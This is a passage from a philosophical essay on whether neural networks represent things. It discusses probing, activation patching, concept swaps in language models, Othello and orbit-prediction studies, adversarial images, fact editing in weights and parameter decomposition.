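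In the most extreme case, information is present and in use but practically impossible to read. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 and again keeping the remainder gives 17, which is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone who saw only 8, 31 and 17 would have trouble guessing that the computer had multiplied 2 by 4.

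The encryption example shows that failing to find a feature is weak evidence that it is absent, although there is no reason to think that networks encrypt their activations, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculations are generally too slow for many practical uses. The difficulty of finding features also makes Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem harder to detect, because the features for which we have no concept may be complicated, and standard analyses are most likely to miss complicated features.

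### Why reading activations cannot show use

The positive results on the information test are strong. Networks carry information about many things that people have words for, including some that nobody labelled during training. Researchers can often read this information from a single unit or a weighted sum of units. But made-up word categories and networks with random weights can also pass the test, so it matters a great deal whether the network uses the information.

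Reading a layer's activations cannot show whether the network uses the information in them, because that depends on what happens after the layer. If we set all the dog unit's outgoing weights to zero, the network could no longer use the unit, but its activations would be just as informative about dogs. With its outgoing weights set to zero, the aeroplane unit from 2020 would keep the same overlap score and accuracy, and a probe or an autoencoder trained on that layer would give the same results.

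Reading the later layers too would not show that the network uses this aeroplane unit. Any information about aeroplanes in those layers may have come through another aeroplane unit. And if the network tends to answer "airfield" whenever this unit is active, that may be because runways trigger both the unit and the answer.

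## Evidence from changing activations and from new situations

To find out whether the network uses the aeroplane unit, we have to change the unit and leave everything else alone. Suppose we show the network an aeroplane on a runway and hold the unit at zero. The runway can still influence the answer through the rest of the network. If the score for "airfield" drops, the unit was contributing to it. If the score stays the same, either the network doesn't use the unit or another unit did the same job. A drop is good evidence because the picture no longer determines the unit's value, so a common cause such as the runway cannot explain the change.

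### Copying a state from one input to another

Switching a unit off shows at most that it matters to the output. A radio goes silent if we take out its fuse, but the fuse doesn't represent the music. We learn more if we replace a state with the one that a different input would have produced, and check whether the output changes as it should if the state represents what we think it does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls this an "interchange intervention", and other researchers call it activation patching.

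Suppose a network monitors four switches and outputs whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that the switches match in both pairs or differ in both. It contains two copies of the difference network. One copy outputs p, which is 1 if the first two switches are in different positions and 0 if they match. The other outputs q, which is defined the same way for the last two. The network outputs "alike" if p equals q.

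| Run | Switches | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up, up, up, down | 0 | 1 | unlike |
| B | up, down, up, up | 1 | 0 | unlike |
| A, with p copied from B | up, up, up, down | 1 | 1 | alike |

Copying p from run B into run A changes the answer to "alike", although no switch has moved. This should happen if p carries information to the rest of the network about whether the first two switches differ. One success is weak evidence when there are only two possible answers, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the predicted answer appears.

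### Trees and smudges in an image generator

In 2018 Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to a network that generates pictures instead of classifying them. Such a generator learns by competing with a second network, which tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The researchers looked for units whose activity matched trees in the generated pictures and switched them off by setting them to zero. Boge reports that the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the generator produced. By activating units that matched doors at a chosen place, the researchers could also add a door to a building, but not to the sky. The effect of the door units therefore depended on what else was in the picture.

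These experiments show very clearly that the generator uses its tree units. It is harder to say what would make a tree unit wrong, because the generator has no existing scene to misrepresent. The units are more like an architect's instructions than a surveyor's report. Instructions for a house that doesn't exist yet can't be mistaken about it, even if a builder carries them out badly. If representations must be capable of misrepresenting, the tree units are at best an unusual case of representation.

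Boge takes the removal experiment to show that the units play the causal role that a person's concept plays when she draws a tree. He compares removing them to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients appear to lose particular concepts. The reason to think that these patients have lost a concept, and not just a word, is that those who fail to name an object also tend to fail to sort it, define it or match it to a word. But the generator only makes pictures, so nobody could check whether its tree units matter for any other task.

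Boge calls the units proxies mainly because a different set of units produced greyish-violet smudges. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching this second set off. Boge argues that no person would learn to connect beds with smudges. He doubts that anything is meaningful to the generator if smudges are as meaningful to it as beds are.

The success of the repair counts against this argument, because if removing the smudges improved the pictures, the generator's ability to draw beds can't have depended much on the smudges. A printer with a dirty roller also puts smudges next to beds, but those smudges aren't evidence about the file it is printing. Boge's more modest claim, that correlations between patterns of pixels explain the generator's pictures equally well, is harder to dismiss because the generator learned only from pictures.

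### Editing the board of an Othello player

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from such games. It learned to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or shown a board.

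The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer did this well, but linear probes did poorly. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions largely fitted the edited board rather than the one the moves had produced. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't just have been relying on memorised positions from its training.

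The edited network gives answers that are wrong for the actual game but right for the game its activations describe. We would expect this if the activations represent the position and the experimenters have made them misrepresent it. However, the list of moves doesn't distinguish wooden discs from any other 64-part system with the same rules. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the activations represent the state of the game, but not that they represent a physical board.

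Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work very well on the slightly different question of whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. They could also edit the board state encoded in the activations just by adding a direction to them.

What a linear probe is trained to detect matters because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two statements. The disc is black if exactly one of them is true: that it belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that it is White's turn. If the activations encode each statement along its own direction, no weighted sum of the two can give the colour. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, although the activations contain, in a simple form, everything needed to work it out. The researchers had been looking for black and white when the network was tracking whether each disc was "mine" or "yours".

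### Swapping a spider for an ant

Language models deal with far more than 64 squares, so training a separate probe for every concept would be slow. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that needs no labelled examples. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculate a direction in each layer. Nudging the activations in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand passages so that the direction reflects a general tendency rather than one particular sentence.

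They can then swap two concepts. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, the swap gives it 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears among the words that the model's middle layers favour. When the researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, it answers 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step like this one, such swaps made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

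The "ant" direction may already contain a little of the number 6, in which case the swap inserts the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model apparently identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

The method may also find only one of several states that would have worked. The researchers therefore obtained a pattern for each intermediate concept in another way, by averaging the activations for prompts that implied it. They split each pattern into a part that they could build from a few word directions, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, and a remainder. They then made swaps for 90 prompts.

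| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the averaged pattern built from word directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the pattern | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The small part of the pattern therefore produces most of the effect. The rest has some effect, mainly because later layers use it to reconstruct the word directions. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' warning that variance is a poor guide to importance.

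The same swap can affect different tasks. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. We would expect this more from a concept than from a unit that helps with a single task. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its states for them may not line up with the directions for single words.

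These results are strong evidence that the model uses these states, but not that the states have every property one might want from a representation. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, so that effect is expected. Their effect on steps that never appear in the output is more surprising. The swap also doesn't show whether a state represents ants or only the way people write about ants, since the model would answer 6 in either case.

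### When the model can do without "Spanish"

Gurnee and colleagues also found a concept that was readable in four tasks but affected the answer in only two. They gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, the four tasks were to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, and say whether it switched languages partway through.

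"Spanish" appeared among the favoured words about equally often in all four tasks. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

Reading the activations alone would have led to the same verdict for all four tasks. The swap shows that this state matters for naming the language and reasoning about it, but hardly at all for writing it. The model must still use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, so at least one other state must carry that information. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the" representation of Spanish is in use without saying which state we mean.

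In a similar experiment, the model read passages with lines of a fixed length. When the researchers shifted the number words in its activations from the forties to the sixties, the model gave the length of one line as 65 characters instead of 46. But when it continued the passage, it still broke lines in the same place.

### When the mapping does the work

In all these experiments, researchers rely on a mapping to decide which part of an activation to treat as "spider" or as the colour of a disc. Such mappings raise a version of a problem that philosophers know from the theory of computation. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was far too easy to meet. Requiring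 that interventions on the system also match interventions on the computation might avoid the problem.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this is not enough if the mapping can be as complex as we like. In the method they examine, a reversible function translates a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. Each step in a proposed algorithm, such as p in the network with four switches, has its own block of these numbers. Researchers swap a block between two inputs, translate the result back into activations and let the network continue. They train the function until the network's answers match the algorithm's.

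According to the theorem, some function of this kind will match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
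- The network has enough units in the right order to give each step of the algorithm a place of its own.
- The network solves the task.

The mapping can succeed because it can compute the algorithm's answer itself. If different inputs never produce the same activations, a complicated enough function can identify exactly which inputs were used in a swap. It can then set the activations so that the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Sullivan's keys have a similar problem, because a long enough key could turn a page of random digits into facts about moles.

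Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable for many networks, with some exceptions. For example, the third can fail because in some language models, certain words in the vocabulary can never be the top prediction. In their experiments, even the fifth assumption was unnecessary. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this, but the researchers could still match them to an algorithm that does. Models with random weights matched it perfectly at every size.

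### What limiting the mapping achieves

The result changes if the researchers allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. With this restriction, the match between a 410-million-parameter model and the algorithm roughly followed the model's own progress, starting out poor and coming close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. A trained network's success on this test is informative because a random network fails it.

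But we can use this limit only if we assume that networks encode concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss those. If we allow more complex mappings, the test may become too easy to pass. This is the dilemma in their title, and they know of no principled way to choose the right degree of complexity. Even linear mappings sometimes gave more correct answers than the model itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

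It seems more promising to test a mapping on cases that weren't used to build it. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. A mapping that captured how the model tracks the giver should also work for new names. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a complex mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it mostly failed.

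The theorem is also a weaker objection to experiments that do not train the mapping on the outcome of the swaps. Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, so the network's response to an edited board was a real test. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction for "spider" from unrelated passages and used the same swap for every question. If their directions had nothing to do with how the model works out its answers, it would be a remarkable coincidence that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

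### Predicting orbits without gravity

Researchers can also look for representations without examining a network's internals, by giving it a new task and seeing whether it uses what it has supposedly learned. If a network predicts the motion of planets because it represents gravity, it should be able to apply the law of gravitation to other questions about planets.

We can see why good predictions don't settle the matter from a planet that moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees. Its next position is always its current position minus the previous one, coordinate by coordinate. If it has moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87), the next point is (−0.5, 0.87), which is correct. This rule will never fail for this planet, although it mentions neither mass nor force. For a planet that moves by an angle θ at each step, the rule becomes

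next position = 2·cos θ · current position − previous position.

A network could learn many such rules and choose among them by looking at a planet's earlier positions.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits. It predicted the positions of planets accurately for orbits that it had not seen in training. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

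F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The forces that the network predicted implied a nonsensical law instead, and the law changed with the part of the data that the researchers used. They concluded that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. They also tested its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it falls back on when it has to generalise from limited data, and found little inclination towards Newtonian mechanics.

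### How a short memory can lead to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use artificial data on planetary motion, and ask which built-in biases would change this result. One obstacle they identify is that the transformer received positions as tokens, as if each small region of space were a separate word. Words have no built-in order, so the network has to learn that region 7 is next to region 8 and far from region 90. They remove this obstacle by using fewer tokens or by having the network predict coordinates directly as numbers.

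Even then, the network did not learn Newton's mechanics. When it was given many earlier positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued along it. This predicts a planet's path well because planets move in ellipses, as Kepler reported in 1609, decades before Newton explained why. The network developed a Newtonian model only when the researchers limited its input to the last two positions. Two positions give a planet's location and its approximate speed and direction. In Newton's mechanics, that is enough to calculate the planet's next position if the forces are known, but it is too little to fit an ellipse without knowing them.

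The restriction to two positions is a good example of what Kieval calls indirect characterization. It reflects physicists' knowledge that a planet's motion doesn't depend on its more distant past. It supplies much less physics than the design of the network with learned masses, which included two of Newton's laws. Still, a researcher who knew nothing about mechanics would have had little reason to choose two positions instead of a hundred, especially since the longer memory also gave good predictions.

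### Whether the orbit network lacks a representation or has a false one

The network's failure with forces might mean that a representation is absent, partial, or false. To decide which, we first have to ask what the network is supposed to represent. Kepler could not have stated Newton's law of gravitation, but nobody concludes that he didn't represent the planets. Similarly, the failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives little reason to deny that the network represents positions or the shapes of orbits. It is evidence that the network lacks a single representation of force that it uses for every prediction.

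"Partial" is therefore a fair description if we are asking about planetary motion in general. A network that represents ellipses but not forces is like the driver whose map shows only the highways. It can predict well where a planet will be next, but it can't predict what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy.

The network's answers about forces are certainly false, because the researchers had decided that these numbers would stand for forces. It is less clear that the network contained a false representation of force before they trained it on the new task. That training changed its weights, so the strange law may have arisen only then. A network with a false but general law would also apply it consistently. For example, it might use an inverse-cube law for every planet, so that doubling the distance always cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The laws that Vafa and colleagues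 found varied from one part of the data to another, which suggests that the network had no general law, even a false one.

Even this conclusion is tentative, because the quantities behind Newton's law might be present in a form that the extra training failed to pick up, just as Othello colours were hard for a linear probe to find. If researchers found a state that seemed to encode force, they could intervene on it and see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly.

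### Pandas that become gibbons

Tiny changes to a picture, often carefully calculated patterns of noise, can fool image classifiers but not people. The altered pictures are called adversarial images. In a well-known example that Boge discusses, the network GoogLeNet recognised a panda with moderate confidence, then classified the altered picture as a gibbon with even higher confidence. Ordinary photographs can also fool classifiers if they show an object in a strange pose or against an unusual background.

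Engineers can train a classifier to resist one kind of adversarial image, but it often remains vulnerable to others. Kang and colleagues showed in 2019 that simulated snow or fog can cause severe errors, and that heavier snow does not always cause more errors, although it hides more of the object. Other researchers took pictures that a classifier recognised correctly but whose activations were far from those of its training pictures. Slightly shifting or rescaling the pixel values was enough to make the classifier fail.

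Boge imagines a police officer who lets a wanted criminal wearing a little make-up walk past. We would wonder what was wrong with the officer, rather than say that the officer has an unusual concept of the man. In Boge's view, hidden units become correlated with patterns of pixels that usually go with pandas, and a small change can destroy the correlation. He presents this as fairly direct evidence that the network has no concept of a panda, though he grants that it may be weaker than the evidence from the image generator.

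Zhou and Firestone found in 2019, however, that people can often predict which wrong label a classifier will give to an adversarial image. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the comparison with people may be unfair, partly because a classifier must choose from a limited list of labels. A person shown a picture of coloured stripes and allowed to answer only "bus", "bee" or "teapot" might also say "bus".

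We can't tell from the wrong label alone whether the representation is absent or false. Suppose the network's panda unit becomes inactive, its gibbon unit becomes active, and later layers respond to both as they always do. On Harding's account, the network has then misrepresented a panda as a gibbon, which it could not do without representing gibbons. Alternatively, the panda unit may stay active while the noise changes the answer in some other way, in which case the network would have the right information but fail to use it. We would have a case for absence only if no state consistently affected how the network treated pandas. Researchers could investigate this by copying activations from the network's run on the original photograph into its run on the altered one, layer by layer, and finding where the answer changes back to "panda".

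Adversarial images also make it harder to say what the panda unit represents. If the right noise can activate the unit in any picture, one could say it represents pandas-or-that-noise, just as the dog unit might represent dogs-or-wolves.

Boge's conclusion about concepts is easier to defend than a conclusion about representations. He expects a concept to keep working when the task changes slightly, and a classifier that fails after a change nobody can see does not meet this standard. He can therefore call its panda unit a functional concept proxy even if the unit represents pandas in ordinary photographs.

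## Whether the weights are representations for the network itself

Activations last only while a network is processing an input. When an engineer switches off a language model, only its weights and biases remain, but when she switches it back on and asks how many legs a spider has, it still answers 8. So the weights must store what the model needs to give this answer. Boge claims that researchers do not use weights to represent anything, which leaves open whether the weights represent something for the network. If they do, their content must be general, such as that spiders have eight legs.

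### Seventeen propositions and 73 numbers

The idea that weights store knowledge is older than deep learning. Millière recounts how, in the 1980s, new training methods revived connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, held that a network's knowledge lies in its connections.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a radical conclusion from this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a network to judge whether 16 simple propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases. They then trained a second network of the same design on the same propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". Both networks learned the right answers, but their weights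 differed throughout, and the researchers could not point to any weight or small group of weights that held the extra proposition.

We ordinarily think that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, but go only to send e-mail. In the network, many weights contribute to every answer, and the same weights store all the propositions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur had caused a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

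### Two facts in two weights

The comparison of the two networks is good evidence that single weights do not store single propositions. It does not rule out every other way of dividing the weights, as an even smaller network shows. Suppose a network with two inputs and no hidden units gives the number of legs an animal has:

legs = w1·x1 + w2·x2

The code for a dog is (1, 1) and the code for a hen is (1, −1). With weights of 3 and 1, the network gives the number of legs as 3 + 1 = 4 for the dog and 3 − 1 = 2 for the hen. The 3 is the average number of legs and the 1 is half the difference, so neither weight on its own stores the number of legs for either animal. To make the network give five for the dog and still give two for the hen, we would have to change both weights, to 3.5 and 1.5.

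But we can also write (3, 1) as the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1), and see what each pair does by itself.

| Weights | Answer for dog | Answer for hen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (the whole network) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each fact now has its own component, although both components use both weights. The division works because the codes for the two animals do not interfere. If we add a goat with the code (1, 0), the network outputs three legs for it, and no two weights give the right answer for all three animals. It is therefore an open question whether a larger, non-linear network can be divided as neatly.

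### What a stored fact explains

Ramsey later came to doubt that the weights represent anything. His point about weights in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) was that a part can dispose a mechanism to behave in a certain way without representing anything, as the doorbell illustrates.

In a 2000 paper, Dan Haybron defended explanations that cite stored information. He distinguished storage that is spread over many weights from storage in which the same weights hold many items at once. Spreading poses no problem for these explanations, since a slogan painted across twenty boards is still one slogan, and we can take it down without touching any other. Only the sharing of weights casts doubt on whether a particular item caused the output, and Haybron argued that the explanations hold even then. The two-weight network illustrates how they might. It outputs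 4 for a dog because of the component (2, 2), since removing that component would change the output to 0, while removing the other would change nothing.

This helps with the problem about Alice's beliefs but not with Ramsey's later doubt. We can also tell which of two doorbells rang without saying that either hammer represents anything.

In *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007), Nicholas Shea proposed that in some networks that classify things, the vehicles of content are clusters of hidden activations rather than weights. Suppose the activations for all the dogs in the training photographs lie close together, far from those for cats. If a new photograph of a dog produces activations in the same cluster, the later layers process it as they did the others. We can then explain why the network classifies the new photograph correctly by saying that the cluster represents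 dogs. Two networks with quite different weights can have matching clusters, so an explanation based only on weights would leave out what their successes have in common.

### Tacit knowledge

On Shea's proposal, the weights produce the representations, and they can be described as a form of tacit knowledge. English speakers say "big red car" and not "red big car", although most of them could not state a rule for adjective order. They may have no internal sentence that states the rule either. Something in them disposes them to put the words in that order. On this middle position, a network's weights similarly dispose it to form the right activations without being representations themselves.

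Gareth Evans proposed in 1981 that tacit knowledge requires more than a reliable disposition. He imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the 20 words. Both understand all 100 sentences. But if the second speaker forgets a name, she stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first can forget any sentence and still understand the others. Only the second speaker has a single state responsible for her understanding of all ten sentences, so Evans credited only her with tacit knowledge of what the name means.

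One reason to call weights tacit knowledge rather than representations is that later layers take activations as input, while no layer takes the weights as input. Activations are in this respect like a recipe that a cook consults, and weights are like her habits. But the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a unit that multiplies an activation of 3 by a weight of 2 would get the same result if the two values were swapped, and the computer fetches both from memory. In a transformer's attention heads, activations also multiply other activations. So we cannot tell from a number's place in a multiplication whether it is more like the recipe or the habit. The clearest remaining difference is that only activations change with the input.

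Some part of the weights passes Evans's test if it is responsible for a whole family of answers and other answers do not depend on it. Experiments can show whether any part passes, but they are unlikely to settle which word is better.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made one of the best-known attempts to find a single fact in a language model. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the activations for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, was especially effective at bringing back the right answer.

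Meng and colleagues concluded that the weights in these middle layers store such facts. To test this, they treated one matrix of weights as a memory like the two-weight network, with a code for the subject as input and facts about it as output. They calculated a change to the matrix that would produce a new output for one code while changing the outputs for other codes as little as possible. In the two-weight network, the corresponding change of adding 0.5 to both weights raises the output for the dog from four legs to five and leaves the output for the hen unchanged. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. It also almost always gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question, though edits sometimes affected its answers about similar subjects.

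The edited weights come close to passing Evans's test, because one edit affects the answers to a range of related questions. But the range is narrower than we would expect if the weights held a proposition. Meng and colleagues noted that the edits work in one direction. A model that has learned that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle may need a separate edit before it names the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in Seattle.

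Peter Hase and colleagues then reported a more basic problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they measured how strongly restoring the activations in a layer brought back the answer, and how well they could change the fact by editing the weights in that layer. The two measurements were almost unrelated. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than where the fact seemed to be.

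A successful edit shows that a group of weights can hold a fact, but it is weak evidence that those weights held the old one. Similarly, we can colour the water from a tap by adding dye anywhere along the pipe, which doesn't show that the reservoir is where we added it. Restoring activations is also limited, because it shows where information about Seattle is flowing but not which weights supplied it.

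### Splitting all the weights at once

Instead of guessing where a fact is, one could divide all the weights into parts and see what each part does. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of equally long lists, which they call parameter components. They look for a division in which the components add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. In the two-weight network, the division into (2, 2) and (1, −1) meets the second condition better than the division into single weights, (3, 0) and (0, 1), because the network needs only one component for the dog instead of two.

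They imagine a network that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The units involved might be scattered over several layers, but together they would form one component that we could remove without affecting any answer that does not depend on that fact. If real networks have such components, Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right to look for them but looked in the wrong place.

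Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose correct components they had worked out in advance. One network passed five features through two units, so it had to use superposition. The method found five components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though they were about 11 per cent too small. Another network had 50 hidden units but had to compute 100 functions of the form x + max(x, 0). The method found a component for each function, although each function used several units and shared them with others. It also found them, with more errors, when the researchers divided the 50 units between two layers.

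These results favour groups of weights over single weights, and the groups can overlap and cross layers. Braun and colleagues think the groups are better seen as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as representations of properties of the input. This fits the tacit-knowledge view well.

The method takes too much computation for large networks, since every component is as big as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use smaller pieces, each of which responds to one pattern of activations in one layer and produces one pattern as output. They also changed how they identify the pieces the network needs for a given input. A second network predicts which pieces are unnecessary, and they then weaken those pieces by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. On the network with five features, the sizes of the components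 were now wrong by less than 1 per cent.

The two methods disagree about the network with 100 functions. Both divide the weights leading into the hidden units into 100 parts, one for each function. But the earlier method also found about 100 parts in the weights leading out of those units, while the later one found 50 pieces that the network always uses together, and which therefore count as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier method was wrong because its setting for how many components could be active at once was badly chosen. They are probably right, but they admit that they had not been sure which answer to expect. If the number of parts a method finds in a toy network can depend on a setting, we should be careful about claiming to have discovered the vehicles in a real one.

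### A language model in 38,912 pieces

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the general reasoning behind this approach, which is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. That seems fair, but training adjusts the same weights for a huge number of examples, so the mechanisms may not be separable.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this with a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 do anything. On average, the model needed only 205 of these at each position in a text. Many have recognisable jobs. For example, one is active for the word "it" and another for conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

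The new method searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would do the most damage, rather than relying only on random removals. This makes it harder to pass off invented pieces as parts of the model. Without such a check, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, which would reproduce the model's answers perfectly but amount to a look-up table that has nothing to do with how the model works. As further evidence that they had not invented the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the procedure with between half and four times as many pieces available, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

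They also edited by hand a piece that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, for instance after the colon in ":)". They changed what this piece produced so that the model completed the emoticon with the letter "o" instead. Training a small set of added weights on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they chose a favourable case. But they chose the piece by studying the model's own weights, so the edit is better evidence of what those weights were already doing than an edit to a layer chosen by trial and error.

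The decomposition is far from complete. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. When the researchers kept each piece only to the extent that it seemed necessary for the text at hand, the error rose to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9 per cent of its training. Some combinations of the pieces that seemed unnecessary also matter. Removing the combinations that a short search picked out did fairly little damage, but a search 16 times as long found combinations whose removal wrecked the model's output.

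There is moderately good evidence that groups of weights in this model have separate functions. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks other than toys have such mechanisms. No one has shown that one of these groups stores a proposition about the world rather than a pattern in English, such as which words tend to follow "it".

### Networks with few connections

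Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. What remained had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as what remained when they did the same to ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

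In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The part of the network that does this has only nine connections. One unit becomes active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. We can state what a single weight here does, for example that it makes the second unit negative when the mark is single.

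Another model must close a list with either one bracket or two. It adds up a signal from every opening bracket, divides by the length of the text so far, and writes two brackets if the result is high enough. Because it divides by length, it should fail on long lists. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in a text of ten symbols give 2/10 = 0.2, which is enough, but in a text of 40 symbols they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does fail on longer lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this unexpected failure is strong evidence that they had understood what the weights do.

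*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim from a few hand-picked circuits to single weights in general. It reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, and that this is not true of ordinary models, where the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

Of all the results on language models, these give the most support to the view that single weights are representations, but even here most of the content belongs to the activations. Gao and colleagues say that units often correspond to simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested, and that the weights encode connections between these concepts. A weight that makes one unit respond to another is more like a rule for moving from one thought to the next than like a thought. The result also depends on training models to be sparse,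 which is unusual. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models, so we may learn little from sparse models' weights about the weights of the models people use.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The sparse and ordinary transformers differ in what they can do as well as in their weights. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that do exactly the same thing. Each network is a neural field that draws one picture, using each point's coordinates and its distance from the centre.

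The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose the most interesting as parents, and got a new generation drawn by networks slightly different from the parents' networks. Over many generations, the networks also grew new units and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that drew it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights, and trained it in the usual way until it drew an effectively identical skull.

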